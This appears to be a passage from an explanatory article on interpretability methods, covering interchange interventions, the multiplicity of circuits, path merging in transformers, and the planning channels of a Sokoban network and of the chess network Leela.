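The theorem shows that all sufficiently competent agents encode information about what actions do, but it doesn't imply that they search. For example, a greedy agent on an open grid can be given any cell as its goal. If the goal is the cell directly above, the agent moves up and arrives, so an observer can infer where "up" leads. Repeating this for other cells recovers most of the map, even though the agent never looks beyond one step. A huge table of optimal moves for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, and using it would involve no search. *General agents contain world models* also notes that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

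Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must model distinctions that its goals never test. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result for agents that must remember which of several environments they are in. If a near-optimal agent passes through the same state in two environments, its memory must distinguish them there when they require different actions, but not when one action is good enough in both.

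Suppose an agent can't see the U-shaped wall and can only remember having bumped into it. At S, moving right is optimal with or without the wall, so the agent can choose the optimal move there without remembering which board it is on. One cell further right, it should go up or down if there is a wall and right if there isn't, so an agent without that memory will choose the wrong move on one of the two boards.

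## Matching a circuit to a known algorithm

Search and a simple rule can produce the same moves, so a claim that a network runs a particular algorithm needs evidence from inside the network. A solver is a natural source of candidate algorithms because its code specifies every intermediate step. Researchers can check whether the network's activations behave like those steps. But a network can pass this check for an algorithm it doesn't run, or fail it because it solves the task by a different, equally effective method.

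### Swapping a variable between two inputs

An algorithm computes intermediate variables between its input and its output. To test whether an agent uses a particular algorithm, a researcher first proposes a mapping that specifies which activations hold each variable and what value of the variable each activation value represents.

An interchange intervention tests the match using two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the source and records the value of one variable, then runs it on the base with that variable set to the recorded value. The output is the prediction for the network. The researcher then uses activation patching to copy the activations mapped to that variable from the network's source run into its base run, and checks whether the network's output matches the prediction.

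Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs in which the two outputs match:

IIA = (1/n²) Σ 1[N(b,s) = A(b,s)].

Here n is the number of possible inputs, and the sum runs over every base b and source s. N(b,s) and A(b,s) are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap, and 1[…] is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. When there are too many pairs to try them all, researchers test a sample.

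Suppose a door is open when exactly one of two switches, x and y, is on. A network with two hidden units has to tell whether it is open:

h₁ = x + y

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)

The network outputs "open" if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5, which is always correct. One candidate algorithm is "at least one switch is on, and not both". Its variable "both" is mapped to h₂, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If both switches are on in the base and off in the source, the algorithm combines "at least one" from the base with "not both" from the source, and outputs "open". In the network, h₁ stays at 2 and h₂ becomes 0, so the output is also "open". The algorithm and the network agree on all 16 pairs, so the IIA is 1.

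If we map "both" to h₁ instead, with 2 meaning yes, the same swap sets h₁ to 0 and leaves h₂ at 1, so the network outputs "closed" where the algorithm predicts "open". Only 6 of the 16 pairs match, for an IIA of 37.5%. The test therefore rejects this wrong mapping, even though the network never makes a mistake.

The test is less good at rejecting a different algorithm. The algorithm "closed if the switches match" has one variable, "match", which can be mapped to both hidden units together. Swapping both units makes the network give the source's answer, and swapping "match" makes the algorithm do the same, so the IIA is again 1. In general, swapping everything the output depends on produces the source's answer. Any correct algorithm with a variable that determines the answer will therefore pass when that variable is mapped to everything the output depends on, provided that the activations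 determine the variable's value.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rival explanations in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or, the function in the door example. They found 85 circuits that still gave every right answer with the rest of the network removed. They could label each circuit's units with logic gates in an average of about 536 ways consistent with its activations. Starting from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

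As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mapped algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates.

These counts overstate how much the explanations differ. For another exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas, out of 56, that had perfect mappings. Two of them, "at least one, and not both" and "neither both nor none", are the same statement with the labels reversed, and they map to the same units. The other two compute the answer and then check again that at least one input is on, which can't change the answer. Exclusive-or also has only four possible input combinations, so there are few cases where the explanations could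 differ. But the problem also occurs beyond logic gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that made no errors.

A network that appears to run a solver's algorithm may instead use a heuristic. Breadth-first search explores outwards from a cell until it reaches the goal, then returns the number of steps. On an open grid, this number always equals the Manhattan distance, which a greedy network uses without searching. Suppose a researcher maps "distance found by the search" to the activations that hold the greedy network's distances, then swaps those activations between boards. Every swap changes the move exactly as it would if the network searched, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 even though the network doesn't search.

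Swapping that variable on open grids cannot expose the error, because the variable has the same value under both algorithms. Swapping it on boards with walls could, since the two distances differ there. Testing a variable that only the search has, such as the list of cells waiting to be explored, could also expose the error.

### Different circuits for one task

Having many valid circuits would matter less if they all worked the same way. Two 2026 studies of language models seem to have conflicting findings on whether they do.

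In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the method and the task fixed and varied only the words. The models saw a sequence of words, then the beginning of that sequence again, and had to copy the word that had come next the first time. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75. Their method removes a connection if doing so hardly changes the output.

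Circuits from different bands looked different. In the largest model, two such circuits shared an average of 36.6% of all the connections in either. But two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, which means that much of the difference came from the extraction.

The researchers then added the connections found for only one band to those common to all conditions. The resulting gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the connections' own band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ in structure but carry out the same computation. As a check, they trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference.

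However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits extracted with common words were right 71.7% of the time on rarer words, while circuits extracted with rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words kept more connections.

They also report an IIA of at least 0.94 between bands in the four larger models, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they swapped all of a layer's activations at the position where the model predicts the next word. In late layers, these activations largely determine the output, so swapping them should give the source input's answer whatever computation produced them, as swapping both hidden units did in the door example.

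Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied one model, GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, including how to ablate connections and how to score the result. Of the 15,840 combinations of these choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

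On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which is calculated the same way as error consistency, was 0.015, so two circuits with the same accuracies but independent errors would agree almost as often. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

### Whether the two studies conflict

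One study measured whether parts of a circuit keep working on other inputs, and the other measured whether two circuits fail on the same examples. Two circuits can share a mechanism and still fail on different examples, because removing the rest of the network may damage each circuit differently.

Many of Mahale's circuits also barely do the task. A third of them have only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits are about 51% accurate, roughly what random guessing between the two names would give. Low agreement between such circuits doesn't show whether accurate circuits work the same way. The largest circuits reach about 95% accuracy, but kappa then depends on a few errors.

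Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits might also have a low kappa. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracy on their own band ranged from 88% to 96% across these models. If their errors were unrelated, pairs would agree on 79% of examples at the lower accuracy (0.88² + 0.12²) and 92% at the higher. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the reported agreement is about what accuracy alone would produce.

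So the results are probably compatible, even though the conclusions conflict. The transfer experiments are good evidence for a shared mechanism in the copying task, and Mahale's kappa doesn't rule out a shared mechanism in GPT-2. Running the same transfer experiments on Mahale's accurate circuits could show whether there is one.

Mahale also found that a circuit's main layers varied with the extraction settings, which is more troubling for anyone comparing a circuit with a solver. Across settings, 47.9% of the circuits were mainly in early layers and 43.6% mainly in late ones. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in whether their main layers were early, middle or late. A researcher who compares a single circuit with an algorithm could easily get a different result by changing a setting that looked harmless.

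### A path-finding method with no frontier

The opposite error occurs when a network has a sound algorithm and the researcher tests for a different one. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained six-layer transformers on directed graphs with up to 41 nodes. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path between them. A network trained on random graphs, where the goal was usually one or two steps away, did poorly on longer paths. Another, trained on graphs designed so that shortcuts fail, was almost perfect, even when the task required looking 20 steps ahead.

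Saparov and colleagues found that the network works on all the nodes at once. For each node, it stores a set of nodes that can be reached from there. If node 1's set includes node 3, and node 3's set includes node 5, a layer can merge the two sets, adding node 5 to node 1's set. Breadth-first search is the obvious candidate, but if each layer moved the frontier one step further from the start, six layers couldn't look 20 steps ahead, even working from both ends.

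Merging two sets can double the distance they cover. Starting from sets that cover one step, this is how far the two methods get:

| Further rounds | Breadth-first search | Merging sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 1 step |
| 1 | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| 2 | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| 3 | 4 steps | 8 steps |
| 4 | 5 steps | 16 steps |
| 5 | 6 steps | 32 steps |

A test that looked for the frontier of a breadth-first search in successive layers would find some agreement in the early layers and none in the later ones. The researcher might conclude that the network starts a search and then switches to a heuristic. That would be a false negative, because the network has an exact method that needs fewer rounds than breadth-first search.

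Saparov and colleagues found path merging by tracing it through individual inputs. They changed one attention weight at a time to see which affected the answer, then altered the input to see what information each important weight depended on. They counted an input as explained only if an unbroken chain of merges carried every node on the path through to the output. On 2,000 new graphs, path merging explained almost all the examples in the trained networks, while the same analysis did not identify it in an untrained network.

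The untrained network shows that the analysis doesn't find path merging everywhere, but it is an easy control because a random network can't do the task. A harder control would be a trained network that finds paths in another known way. Saparov and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging on some examples.

Even a test for path merging could produce a false negative if it were too strict. Many of the merges didn't combine the largest sets available, probably because the network had more layers than it needed. A mapping in which every set doubles at every layer would have an IIA below 1, even though the network merges sets.

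Later work by Ye and colleagues supports the general picture, since their limit on path length also grows exponentially with the number of layers. But the networks that led Cohen and colleagues to the spectral algorithm seem to work differently, so a test designed around path merging might miss what those networks compute.

### Starting from the weights in Sokoban

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the memory of the DRC network that plays Sokoban to see what each one tracks, without choosing an algorithm in advance. In 20 channels, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box there in a certain direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Most of the other 37 hold the next move or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

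Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done.

The plans grow through kernels, which are small grids of weights that the network applies at every square to combine values from the squares around it. One kind of plan-extension kernel copies a high value in a "right" channel one square to the right, which lengthens a path that starts at a box. Another copies it one square to the left, which lengthens a path backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass values between directions, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing a route that has run into a wall.

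When the channels for two directions are both active on one square, they suppress each other, and soon only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both plans stayed active.

They also tested how routes are erased. In 512 levels, they looked for cases where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. This kept that part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as the competition between directions.

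In another experiment, a box had two routes to its target, 7 and 13 squares long. When the researchers started the network with both routes drawn except for two squares in each, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares instead of two, it chose the shorter one. The path channels don't store a route's length. The network chooses whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one. In the first test, both routes connected at the same time, and the network chose the longer one because its values were stronger at that point. A researcher who looked for A*'s "cost so far" in these channels would not find it, even though the network often picks the shortest route.

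The account also led to a fix for larger boards. On boards larger than those used in training, the values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, whereas it had failed above 15 × 15 before the change. Larger factors could make the plans chaotic.

Four more networks trained from different random starting points also had plan-extension kernels, and most of them had competition between directions. These features are therefore unlikely to be quirks of one network, though all five networks have the same design.

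Their account still doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle can alter the chosen plan. It also depends on labels, because the researchers checked what the channels mean against the agent's later moves. Each experiment tests one part of the mechanism. A stricter test would be to write the whole procedure as a separate program and see whether it makes the same moves as the network, including the same mistakes.

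### Tracing one checkmate in Leela

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) attempted something similar for the chess network Leela. They trained replacement layers that approximate each original layer's output with a small number of active features. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a square that the opponent's rook defends". The researchers then changed individual features and measured the effect on the network's move.

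Their main example is a position where White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Leela gives this move only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Three changes affected the probability of the checkmate:

| Change | Probability of checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features from carrying information from the bishop's square to h7 | 23.4% |
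| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

Removing the g2 pawn raised the probability to 91.7%, nearly the same effect as removing the feature. The pawn has no part in the checkmate, but Lin and colleagues suggest that it leads the network to give too much weight to defence, which would fit the preference for safe moves in puzzles that Leela fails.

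They also compared the features that mattered most for each of the network's top two moves in many positions. The two sets overlapped by 7.05% on average, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features, and the researchers interpret the low overlap as parallel reasoning about different moves. But Leela scores each move from just two squares, so moves between different squares could rely on largely separate features even if the network didn't look ahead along either move.

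This is good evidence about which information affects a move, but not yet comparable to the Sokoban account. The features come from layers trained to imitate Leela, and the most detailed experiments use a single position where checkmate is one move away. To make a comparable circuit claim, researchers would need to identify weights in Leela itself that carry out a step, such as passing information about a bishop's control of a square to that square, and show that those weights do so in positions the researchers hadn't chosen.
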